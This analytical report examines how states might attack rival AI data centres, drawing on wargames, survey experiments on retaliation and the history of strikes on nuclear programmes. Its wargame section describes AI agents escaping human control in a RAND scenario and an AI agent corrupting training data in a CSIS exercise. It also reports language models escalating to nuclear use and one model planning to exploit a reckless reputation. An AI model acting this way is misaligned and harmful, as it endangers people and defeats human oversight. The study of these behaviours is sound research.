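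Wayman's distinction suggests that, for AI, how the parties line up is more informative than how many there are. The United States and China hold most of the power at the frontier, which by his findings should limit the size of wars. The states in between matter more for how often wars start. He argues that intermediaries on fairly good terms with both camps can offer a meeting place, mediate and help a government back down without humiliation. He also warns that a threatened state may inflame a second dispute to split the coalition against it. Johor in Malaysia hosts both American and Chinese firms, so its government has reason to want neither side's data centres attacked. If Washington and Beijing made every host choose one supplier of chips, fewer governments would have that reason, and the camps would begin to resemble the tight blocs that were associated with more frequent war in the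 twentieth century.

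## Wargames and simulations with people and with language models

The strikes on data centres in 2026 happened during wartime, so they are weak evidence of how governments at peace would handle such an attack. Researchers study that situation with wargames, in which players act as governments and decide how to respond to a fictional crisis. They also use tabletop exercises, a lighter version in which a facilitator leads a discussion, often without a live opponent. The players are usually people, but in the past few years researchers have also used language models.

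### RAND's exercises on AI crises

RAND ran exercises in a format called "The Day After" long before the current interest in AI. Its *Strategic Information Warfare* describes an early version, in which security officials and telecommunications executives worked through a fictional conflict between Iran and the United States over Saudi Arabia. RAND ran this exercise six times, revising it along the way.

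RAND now uses the format for crises that involve artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human performance across most cognitive tasks. Ten to sixteen players, usually acting as the cabinet-level officials who advise the US president, spend two hours on a crisis that unfolds in two turns. RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations in total. Girven describes the aim as preparedness rather than prediction. Note-takers record what the players argue about and what they wish they had, so the reports contain few counts of what players chose.

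*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of the scenario closest to preventive attack, which is about a Chinese crash programme. Players first learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claims to have already reached AGI and asks the government for help.

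Players who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage called for a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. They also gave more serious consideration to options that would help American AI but could destabilise relations with China. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's threat to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

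All the players in a run heard the same briefing, so these differences came from their beliefs about what AGI would do. This fits the decision rule for preventive attack, which depends on what a government believes about its rival's project. But "countering" China's progress could mean anything from tighter export controls to sabotage, and Predd and colleagues do not report in their summary how many players would have gone that far.

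### Choosing a response before knowing the culprit

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, report four runs in spring 2025 with a total of 50 players, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts. The mix ranged from a run with eleven officials and no analysts to one in which eleven of the twelve players were analysts, nine of them junior.

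The scenario begins with a huge cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks come in from around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in game time, investigators trace the attack to AI agents that have escaped human control and are spreading through the world's computer systems.

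In the first turn, the response players wanted depended on whom they suspected. They said an attack by China would be an act of war, and the United States should respond by pre-empting Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks, which would be hard to do while mobilising against China.

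This makes it dangerous to act on the most likely explanation. If players thought there was a 40% chance that China was guilty and a 30% chance each for terrorists and a rogue AI, China would be the leading suspect, but mobilising against it would have a 60% chance of being a mistake. It would also alienate China when players would need its help if either of the other suspects were guilty. In the exercise, mobilising against China would always have been a mistake, because the AI agents were always responsible in the script.

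Waiting a week would have solved the problem, but players feared further attacks and said this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive responses. They found some steps that made sense whoever was guilty, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. These steps require no accusation and give investigators time to work.

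Nobody played China, so the exercise could not show how Beijing would have interpreted an American mobilisation. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs, which may explain some of the differences between the groups.

### Races between teams, and an attack on AI software

Intelligence Rising is a game about the AI race in which teams with conflicting objectives play through a scenario covering about a decade (*Intelligence Rising*, Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge). *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on 43 games over four years. It reports that races were destabilising, that international cooperation was crucial for limiting catastrophic risks, and that company and national interests were hard to reconcile.

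The evidence for these patterns is a structured interview with the game's three senior facilitators. People who have watched dozens of games are likely to notice things that a single group would miss, but they are also likely to remember the dramatic games best. Their recollections can't establish how many games involved sabotage of a rival or how often the victim retaliated.

The exercise that comes closest to simulating an attack on AI is *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. An AI agent played China against an American side and concentrated on the contractors that move supplies for the US military. In the third move, while the Americans were still trying to defend a wide range of systems, the agent attacked AI-enabled logistics software that they had left undefended. Its targets included training data, model inputs and the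 connections to outside suppliers.

The agent had moved from disrupting systems to corrupting the information that people use to make decisions. This covert sabotage could be hard to recognise, since a forecast based on corrupted data may just look like a bad forecast. But the target was software that helps a military operate, and an attack meant to stop a rival from building more powerful AI might provoke a different response. An agent's choice of targets also depends on its instructions, so the exercise is better evidence that such an attack is possible than that Beijing would choose it.

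### What players consider proportionate

CSIS also ran three wargames about cyberattacks that kill Americans. Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri conclude in *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* that policymakers have no coherent framework for thinking about cyber conflict. The players agreed that recovery at home had to come first, although in the game about China they were eager to leave it to domestic agencies. They disagreed about whether the public would need to see sharp retaliation abroad and struggled to say what response would be proportionate.

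One player argued that a cyber or covert response would not reassure anyone because nobody would know about it. "A physical visual—that's how the American people are," the player said. A government that followed this advice would answer a cyberattack with something people could see, probably physical force.

*Deescalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* argues the opposite, that states can use cyber operations to respond in proportion to an attack and to leave a crisis without losing face or bargaining power. Both views can be right because they concern different audiences. Because few people see a quiet cyber response, it may calm the rival government but disappoint the public at home.

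### A controlled game about hacking nuclear command systems

These exercises gave every group much the same crisis. To find out how a particular capability affects decisions, researchers need groups that differ only in that capability. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) came close to this with a wargame of 580 players in 115 teams. Most players were American, and they ranged from students to senior officials and nuclear specialists.

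Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirs up a revolt in a border region and takes over the region. In the second, it invades, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. The teams wrote a response plan for each scenario, with a list of sixteen actions to choose from.

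Schneider and colleagues randomly varied two facts in the teams' briefings. Some teams learned that they had a cyber exploit, a way of hacking into the neighbour's nuclear command system that would probably stop the neighbour from launching for a time. Some learned that the neighbour had the same kind of access to their team's system. In both cases, according to the briefing, nobody knew how long the effect would last.

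| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| An exploit, and a secure system of its own | 41% | 21% |
| An exploit, and a vulnerable system of its own | 38% | 11% |
| No exploit, and a vulnerable system of its own | 28% | 0% |
| No exploit, and a secure system of its own | 28% | 0% |

None of the teams in the third row used nuclear weapons, although much of the theory of surprise attack would predict the most danger there, since a team that feared losing its weapons might launch them while it still could. Many of these teams' players said the vulnerability made them more careful, because they doubted that their own deterrent would work. The danger came from the teams that had an exploit. In the second scenario, 82% of those with a secure system used the exploit, as did 92% of those with a vulnerable system. Over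 30% of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway.

Hacking also encouraged other attacks. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces. Of these, 20 planned to use the cyber exploit alone, 19 planned to combine it with other attacks, such as air strikes, and four planned to do without it. Players often called the exploit the less escalatory option because it was covert and perhaps deniable.

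The reasons players gave for hacking would also apply to an AI facility. A government with secret access to a rival's training site would have a tool that looks cheap and deniable and might soon stop working. It might also overestimate what the tool could do, as the players seem to have done. They had more confidence in their own exploit than fear of the neighbour's, although the two briefings were worded almost identically.

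The game is also relevant to MAIM, in which each side can sabotage the other. In the first scenario, teams that were themselves vulnerable used their exploit about half as often as teams with secure systems, so fear of being hacked in return had some effect, but by the second scenario it had almost none. If AI rivals behaved the same way, mutual vulnerability would discourage sabotage when the stakes were modest, but not once leaders thought their country's survival was at risk.

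Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit stronger than a real one is likely to be, so that a finding of no effect would have been convincing. The teams also had no live opponent and did not see the consequences of their plans. Only 9% of teams used nuclear weapons in the second scenario, so that part of the comparison depends on about ten teams at most and is much less reliable than the figures on how many teams used the exploit.

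### Language models as players

Researchers can run a simulation with language models hundreds of times in the time it takes to organise one meeting of officials. The software describes a crisis and lists the options, and the model "chooses" one only in the sense that its output names it.

In an early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models run eight simulated nations in scenarios that included a cyberattack. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the models in that study escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern. Some fell into arms races, and a few of those races ended in nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the models were significantly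 more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

Payne's own study used newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves, each as the leader of a nuclear-armed superpower. Every turn, both players announced an intention and picked an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had decided.

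In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. The available actions included eight concessions, ranging from a minor one to complete surrender, but no model chose any of them in any game.

GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and lost all four matches against the other models. With one, it used them in every game and won six of eight matches. After GPT-5.2 had held back for many turns, the other models predicted that it would continue to, sometimes on the same turn that it launched a major nuclear attack.

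Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, such as a fight for the regime's survival, so the games cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the story. Even so, testing GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended games would have given a badly wrong idea of how it behaves.

The games also included accidents. With a small probability, the software replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one and told only that player, so the opponent could not know it was an accident. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident pushed an already extreme choice to the maximum. The models did not always try to correct the misunderstanding. In one game, Gemini's output included a plan to exploit the reckless reputation an accident had given it.

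### How scores and menus shape the results

To compare games, Payne gave each of the 30 possible actions a number: 0 for returning to the starting position, 80 for major conventional operations, 450 for the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The models saw the actions described in words, without the numbers.

The order of the scores is debatable, since a threat of strategic nuclear attack scores 850 but a campaign of actual nuclear strikes on the battlefield scores only 725. GPT-5.2's typical peak score rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one, and 900 falls between the scores for two kinds of threat. RAND's objection to ranking dissimilar acts on a ladder applies to this scale.

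Jensen and colleagues avoid this problem by sorting answers into broad groups. For their benchmark, they gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, varied the wording and the country that the model was advising, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the questions about crises, the model picked one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The share of nuclear answers ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear answers were threats. Gemini chose actual nuclear use most often, but only 1.9% of the time.

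The rate below 2% is measured per choice and Payne's 95% per game, which explains part of the gap between them. Payne's games lasted nearly 16 turns on average, with two players choosing each turn, for a total of about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 1.9% chance of being nuclear use, about 45% of games would include at least one. The rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as the choice of models, the pressure that builds up over a long game and the rules for winning.

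Those rules may also explain why no model made a concession. Every game had a winner, and giving ground brought a player closer to defeat. Real governments can often concede something and describe the result as a success. Payne suggests other explanations, including that training may have made models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

The models sometimes repeat claims from their prompts. Payne's scenarios about a rising and a declining power state that the opportunity may not come again, and the models' reasoning then cites the closing window as a reason to act. Payne counts this as evidence for the theory of preventive war. It shows that the models can apply the theory, but the scenario had supplied the premise. Similarly, the briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, which may account for some of the outputs that treat unpredictability as an asset.

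Small changes in a question can also change the models' answers. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible, three of the eight models chose nuclear options more often. Seven of the eight chose them most often when North Korea was the country asking for advice. This could be a bias or a sensible response to North Korea's circumstances, and the benchmark has no correct answers that would show which it is.

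One part of the benchmark resembles the decision about how to respond to a rival's AI project. The models chose whether a state should intervene forcefully, moderately or not at all against another state's nuclear programme. Only 5 of the 28 possible pairs of models differed significantly in their answers, compared with 27 on the crisis questions. Every question in this part also included a sentence stating that the country's survival was at stake. The theory of preventive attack suggests that this belief matters most, but nobody can tell how much intervention the sentence caused without testing a version that omits it.

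### AI advice when time is short

Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. That promise does not cover who drafts the options or summarises the intelligence, or the decision to bomb a data centre with conventional weapons.

Advice from a language model can change from one request to the next. In the crisis questions, all five answers to the same question agreed 43% of the time, and at least four agreed 67% of the time. An official who asked once would not know whether the answer was typical. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five for a particular crisis. An official who asked five times would have a 67% chance of seeing that recommendation at least once. Anyone who already favoured a threat could keep asking until the model recommended one.

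Consulting several models would help reveal this, because they disagree most about escalation. But leaders in a hurry might take the answer that suits them. A human team resists its leader more. In Schneider and colleagues' game, one player reported that the team had "overruled and impeached" its leader for wanting to use nuclear weapons.

Time pressure can also lead people to give up control before a crisis begins. Some of the teams with a vulnerable command system wanted to let junior commanders launch nuclear weapons, or to automate the launch, so that hackers could not prevent retaliation. One team ordered its commanders to respond with nuclear weapons even to a successful attack on the command system. A government that feared losing the data centres behind its military AI might make similar arrangements. Limited sabotage, or a failure that looked like sabotage, could then set off a response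 that no leader had chosen.

AI could also give leaders more time. The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises wanted to be able to analyse AI systems and cyberattacks quickly, because their other options depended on knowing who was responsible. If AI cut an investigation from a week to a day, a president could wait for the result before responding. This would help only if leaders used the extra time and the analysis was sound. An attacker who had corrupted the data, as the agent in Red Kraken tried to do, could lead a fast investigation to the wrong conclusion.

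### Whether anyone has varied the number of parties

None of these studies ran the same crisis with two parties and then with more. In most of them, only one or two parties made decisions.

| Study | Who made the decisions | Parties making decisions | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predd and colleagues | People advising the US president | One | 6 runs |
| Smith and colleagues | Officials and analysts advising the US president | One | 4 runs |
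| *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* | Teams of people | Several | 43 games |
| Schneider and colleagues | Teams of people | One, facing a scripted rival | 115 teams |
| Rivera and colleagues | Language models | Eight | Several scenarios |
| Payne | Language models | Two | 21 games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Language models | One | About 380,000 answers |

Rivera and colleagues used older models than Payne did, with a different menu of actions and different scenarios. Any of these could explain a difference in the results, so comparing the rows directly can't show, for example, whether eight parties are more or less dangerous than two.

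To test the question, researchers could adapt Payne's game for two, three and five players, keep the models, options and deadlines the same, and count how often any pair went to war and how often a victim blamed the wrong state. Language models would make it practical to run hundreds of such games. Researchers would still need to check the results against games with people, since people and models may differ in ways that matter here, such as how they react to an unexplained attack.

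### Why the percentages do not carry over to real governments

Schneider and colleagues assigned the exploit to teams at random, so any other differences between the teams with it and those without it were due to chance. The exploit is therefore the best explanation for the greater willingness to attack among teams that had it. The 21% figure is much less useful outside the game, because it comes from a scenario in which a severe crisis has already begun and the state can already hack its enemy's command system.

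If such a crisis happened once in 50 years and the state had that access in one crisis out of ten, the annual risk would be 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.21, or about one in 2,400. With a crisis every ten years and access in half of them, it would be about one in 95. Only the 0.21 comes from the game, and uncertainty about the other two numbers changes the result by a factor of 25. Estimating how often states would attack AI facilities would require similar numbers, which nobody has measured either.

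Even the last number measures the behavior of players rather than leaders. Players don't have to live with the consequences of starting a war, which may make them bolder, though those who know that researchers are watching may also behave more responsibly than usual. Adding more players would reduce chance variation but would not remove these differences.

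## Survey experiments on retaliation

After an attack on a data centre, a democratic government has to consider what its voters want. Researchers study voters' reactions with survey experiments, in which each respondent reads one randomly chosen version of a fictional attack. The versions differ in one feature, such as whether the attack was carried out by hackers or aircraft, and everyone answers the same questions about retaliation. If 50% of those who read about aircraft want air strikes in return, but only 35% of those who read about hackers do, the 15-point gap comes either from the method of attack or from chance, because the two groups are otherwise alike on average.

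### Equal damage, unequal support for force

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether Americans respond to the damage an attack does or to the means used. They recruited almost 1,100 US citizens through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (Schneider 2018) lists nine scenarios about an attack on an American power plant. They pair each kind of attack (cyber, conventional or nuclear) with each effect (economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout).

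When a hypothetical attack killed thousands of Americans, 42% of respondents in Kreps and Schneider's survey experiment supported air strikes in retaliation if it was a cyberattack, 55% if it was conventional and 62% if it was nuclear. Kreps and Schneider published these figures in Good Authority, a political science publication, before their full article appeared in 2019. If the nine groups in the experiment were equal in size, each had about 120 people, and chance alone could produce a gap of around 12 points between two of them. The 13-point gap between cyber and conventional attacks is weak evidence by itself. But Kreps and Schneider found lower support for retaliation after cyberattacks across comparable kinds of damage, which chance is less likely to explain.

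*Hacking back may be less risky than we thought* (Marks, 2019) reports that many respondents did not want to hack back. They often feared that the United States would suffer more than its adversaries in a long exchange because it depends more on the internet.

Kreps and Schneider suggest several reasons for the gap. When they ran the survey, no cyberattack had directly killed anyone, so respondents may have struggled to imagine one that killed thousands. A hacker is also harder to identify than a country that has launched missiles. Deaths from a failed power grid would come days later, without visible bombing. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because respondents who read the word "cyberattack" may assume that the culprit is uncertain even if the text doesn't mention it.

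A similar gap appears for theft. The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* reports a survey about the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian hackers got into American government networks. Only 42% of respondents preferred to retaliate with a cyber or physical attack, and another 42% preferred sanctions. When asked about a Russian-sponsored physical theft of personal data, more than two-thirds wanted to retaliate with an attack. The comparison is imperfect because the hack was real and the physical theft was hypothetical. But it suggests that Americans might be more willing to retaliate if a rival sent someone into a building to steal an AI model than if it stole the same model over the internet.

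### Deaths, money and anger

Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of an attack at once and works out the average effect of each. They found that Americans support retaliation in kind against cyberattacks and want a harsher response as damage and deaths rise. According to Inkstick's *Ladder Theory Part II*, respondents treated billions of dollars in damage much like several deaths, while the type of target and the attacker's motive mattered less.

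This support for hacking back is compatible with the reluctance that Kreps and Schneider found, because people can think a cyberattack is the most fitting reply to a cyberattack without being eager to launch one.

In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021) used realistic television news reports about an attack on a railway instead of written descriptions. In the fatal version, a train derailed, killing seven passengers and injuring ten. In the non-fatal version, the attackers stole tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. Each version was presented as either a cyberattack or a conventional attack, and the attacker was never identified. The sample was 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel, about a fifth of whom saw no report. Everyone rated, on a scale from 1 to 6, their support for cyber or missile strikes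 on the attacker.

| What respondents saw | United States | Britain | Israel | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional attack, fatal | 3.21 | 2.80 | 4.23 | 3.42 |
| Cyberattack, fatal | 3.24 | 2.55 | 3.98 | 3.26 |
| Conventional attack, non-fatal | 3.07 | 2.53 | 4.07 | 3.23 |
| Cyberattack, non-fatal | 2.95 | 2.40 | 3.64 | 3.02 |
| No report | 3.45 | 2.61 | 4.23 | 3.33 |

After adjusting for politics, age and other differences, Shandler and colleagues found that the non-fatal cyberattack drew 0.39 points less support for retaliation than the fatal conventional attack. The fatal cyberattack drew only 0.15 points less, a difference that was not statistically significant. They conclude that cyberattacks have a lethality threshold, above which they produce as much support for retaliation as any other attack.

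Deaths seem to narrow the gap in support for retaliation between cyber and conventional attacks, but the evidence that they close it is thin. In both Britain and Israel, support was 0.28 points lower after the fatal cyberattack than after the fatal conventional attack. Both differences fell just short of statistical significance, but with about 120 people in each group, a real difference of that size could easily go undetected. Kreps and Schneider also found a gap, even when the attack killed thousands.

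In the American sample, Shandler and colleagues found no significant difference between any of the four attacks and the conditions they compared it with. The threshold is therefore least certain in the United States, where it would matter most because the country has most of the world's largest AI sites.

Respondents' politics had a bigger effect than the type of attack. Each step to the right on a seven-point political scale raised support by about 0.25 points, so a fairly right-wing respondent (6) would score about one point higher than a fairly left-wing one (2). Nationality also mattered. The lowest Israeli average was higher than the highest American one, although the Israeli sample leaned further right. A state that attacks two rivals' data centres in the same way could therefore face a much angrier public in one country than in the other.

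Shandler and colleagues attribute the demand for retaliation mainly to anger rather than anxiety. They also cite research showing that angry people can become more willing to punish groups only loosely connected to an attacker. That would be dangerous if a data centre failed for unknown reasons and there was an obvious rival to blame. However, the researchers randomly assigned the news reports, not the anger, so something else about the people who became angry could explain part of the link between anger and the demand for retaliation.

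The people who saw no report wanted retaliation about as much as those who saw a fatal conventional attack. Shandler and colleagues had not expected this, so they ran a follow-up with 737 people and found that those who hear only that an attack has happened tend to imagine many deaths. A government that announces an "attack" on a data centre before giving details might therefore face more pressure to retaliate than the facts would produce. Saying early on that nobody died could reduce that pressure.

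### When the culprit is uncertain

Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to uncertainty*, investigated why cyberattacks draw a weaker response. They note that the difference in support for retaliation is puzzling because earlier research had found that people react in psychologically similar ways to cyber and conventional terrorism. Their experiment varied an attack's means and effects, how certain the government was about the culprit, and how long it took to identify one. Covertness, meaning the certainty and timing of attribution, affected support for retaliation most. Doubt about the culprit, rather than the use of computers, may therefore explain part of the gap that Kreps and Schneider measured.

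Hedgecock and Sukin found no evidence that the scale of the damage affected support for retaliation, which was high whatever the attack did. This conflicts with Leal and Musgrave's results and, to some extent, with the lethality threshold. If even the mildest attack in an experiment angers most respondents, a worse one can't raise support much further, which might explain some of the disagreement. The evidence that the public responds in proportion to the damage is therefore weaker than the evidence that it considers how an attack happened and who seems responsible.

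Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024), in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, presented 2,025 American respondents with scenarios that varied the suspect and how certain investigators were of its guilt. Investigators might be 70% certain that China was responsible in one scenario and 40% certain that Britain was in another, as Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) explains. Support for retaliation fell as certainty fell, and it fell more when the suspect was an ally than when it was a rival. A rival's reputation can therefore count against it both with investigators, who suspect it from the start, and with the public, which then demands less certainty before supporting retaliation.

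*Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) defines deniability as having created the political conditions to deny an attack. This differs from doubt about the culprit, because a state can have deniability even when everyone knows it was responsible. For example, Iran denied involvement in the 2019 attacks on Saudi oil facilities despite video evidence.

Sukin and Hedgecock surveyed cadets at the US Military Academy about cyberattacks and attacks by proxies (groups that act on a state's behalf). Deniable attacks made the cadets more likely to choose an escalatory response, but they chose milder responses. One argument for escalating is that retaliating against a proxy does little harm to the state behind it, so a government that wants to deter further attacks may feel it has to do more.

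### What the results imply for a data centre

Power plants and railways are imperfect stand-ins for AI facilities in survey experiments. Voters depend on electricity every day but may never have heard of a particular training run. They might care less about losing the training run, or more if their leaders had told them that the AI race would decide the country's future.

The experiments tentatively suggest that covert cyber sabotage of a training site would produce fairly weak public demand for force. Nobody would die, there would be no explosions, and investigators might take weeks to identify a culprit. A missile strike on the same site would probably produce more demand, even if the building was almost empty, because the attacker would be easier to identify and the public would see the fire on television.

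The public's reaction to the economic loss is the hardest part to predict. The non-fatal attack in Shandler and colleagues' experiment cost tens of millions of dollars, whereas one of the largest AI sites costs tens of billions to build. People might react to billions of dollars in damage from the destruction of such a site as they would to an attack that killed several people. But the railway thieves took money from ordinary passengers, and voters may feel less sympathy for a technology company that loses its chips.

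The earlier decision rule for preventive attack used invented figures that put the expected harm from retaliation for covert sabotage at a fifth of that for a kinetic attack. These survey results support a lower figure for sabotage, but not such a large difference. Kreps and Schneider found that, for equal loss of life, support for air strikes was only about a quarter lower after a cyberattack than after a conventional one. The rest of the reduction would have to come from the sabotage doing less damage or escaping detection.

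All of these experiments measure how people want to respond to an attack, so they can't show whether voters would support a preventive strike on a rival's AI project, which would mean accepting the risk of war before the rival had harmed them.

### Voters, cadets and officials

Most of the respondents were members of the public, who do not decide whether to retaliate but can restrain leaders or push them to act. According to Georgia Tech's summary of Shandler's view, voters "won't write a blank check" for retaliation after every attack. Public reluctance can also make a threat less credible. Kreps and Schneider argue that Americans would see nuclear retaliation for a cyberattack as excessive, so an adversary might not believe a threat to carry it out.

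The cadets resemble officials more than the other samples do. They have military training and some may one day advise a president, but they have never had to take responsibility for starting a war, so their answers are better evidence of how junior officers think than of what a cabinet would do.

Some survey results from the public do match those from simulations. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) reports a survey of 800 people alongside a crisis simulation. About 52% of respondents chose to de-escalate, 30% chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% preferred escalatory offensive action. The simulation players were also cautious about escalating in cyberspace. This agreement makes it less likely that the respondents' restraint came only from answering an online questionnaire, but it doesn't show that either group would be as restrained in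 a real crisis.

Most of these studies surveyed Americans, so they give no direct evidence about public opinion in China or Russia, or about how much leaders there would heed it. Public opinion also cannot affect the response to an attack that a government keeps secret.

The experiments also simplify the conflict to one attacker and one victim. Even Jardine and colleagues, who varied the suspect between scenarios, did not ask respondents to weigh several suspect states at once, as a government with several rivals would have to.

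Respondents also recommend a response without seeing how the other side reacts. People who approve of one cyberattack in return might become less supportive if the rival's reply shut down their bank. Kreps and Schneider expected the American public to oppose a long and damaging cyberwar for much the same reason. But if the reply killed someone, the anger that Shandler and colleagues measured could make the same people demand more retaliation.

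## Historical record: attacks on nuclear programmes

Unlike survey respondents, governments that choose to attack a rival's project have to carry out the attack. They have faced this decision several times since the Second World War, mostly over nuclear programmes. These programmes are the closest historical match for a feared AI project, because a bomb could permanently change the balance of power between two states, and building one takes years of work at large plants that a rival can find and attack.

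*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examines why states attack nuclear sites in countries that do not yet have nuclear weapons. It compiles the cases from 1941 to 2000, including attacks that governments seriously considered but did not carry out.

### How often states have attacked

The number of attacks depends on the definition. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, finds more than a dozen since 1941. A count of every raid meant to delay a weapons programme, in war or peace, comes to 16 between 1942 and 2007. The Belfer Center's 2011 policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* says that arguably only three were discriminate attacks on nuclear infrastructure: the Allied operations against a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway, Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor in Iraq and its 2007 raid on a reactor in Syria.

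Most of the other attacks took place during wars. Iran and Iraq each hit the other's nuclear sites in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraq's in 1991. These raids delayed weapons programmes less than peacetime attacks did, because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. Some Iraqi facilities survived 1991 because American planners did not know they existed.

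The near misses were at least as dangerous. In the 1980s Indian leaders repeatedly considered destroying Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, and Indira Gandhi approved a plan that her government called off at the last minute. Pakistani officials considered attacking Indian sites in 1984. Fuhrmann thinks an Indian raid could well have led to war. (The two countries later agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations.)

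### What made an attack likely

Fuhrmann and Kreps find that a state was more likely to attack, or consider attacking, if it had already fought the target, if the target had a highly autocratic government, and if their foreign policy interests diverged. Algeria illustrates the first condition. It may have wanted nuclear weapons and was slow to consider normal relations with Israel, but the two countries had no history of major war, and Israel did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants.

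FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in a database of replications, records that other researchers reran the original code on the original data and got the same estimate for past conflict. The estimate is 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 to 4.8. Past conflict clearly raises the risk, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Rerunning the code also can't show whether Fuhrmann and Kreps classified each case correctly.

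They also report that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor concern about international condemnation deterred states. But Fuhrmann's own survey includes counterexamples. American officials decided against bombing China and North Korea partly because they expected the military consequences to be too severe. India spared Kahuta partly because it feared condemnation.

One possible explanation is that the data include attacks that were considered as well as those that were carried out. A government that orders plans for a strike but drops them for fear of war still counts as having considered one. Fear of retaliation may therefore deter leaders from attacking much more than it deters them from asking for plans. For AI, this would mean that preparations to attack data centres are a weak predictor of whether an attack will follow.

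The completed attacks are also a biased sample. Suppose governments consider attacking ten programmes, five in weak states with one vital plant each and five in states that could hit back hard. They attack four of the weak states and none of the strong ones, and no large war follows. Someone looking only at those four attacks would conclude that such attacks are safe, when the attackers had avoided the dangerous ones. The evidence available to historians is biased too, because plans that came to nothing are easiest to find in countries that open their archives.

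### Osirak, 1981

Iraq bought the Osirak reactor from France, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected it. Iranian jets damaged it slightly in September 1980, days after Iraq invaded Iran. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed it, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin defended the raid as preventing another Holocaust. In terms of the earlier decision rule, he equated an Iraqi bomb with the loss of the whole country, and a loss that large would justify an attack even if the chance of a bomb were fairly small.

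Iraq knew Israel had attacked it, but it was already fighting Iran and did not strike back at the time. Libya wanted to raid Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, in retaliation and asked Iraq and the Soviet Union for help, but neither showed much interest. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona ten years later, during the Gulf War, but they landed nowhere near it.

Scholars still dispute the raid's effect on Iraq's programme. The conventional view is that it may have kept Iraq from having a bomb before the Gulf War. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts this, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, uses new Iraqi sources to argue that the attack set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also pushed Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route.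 Despite the programme's gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability a decade later.

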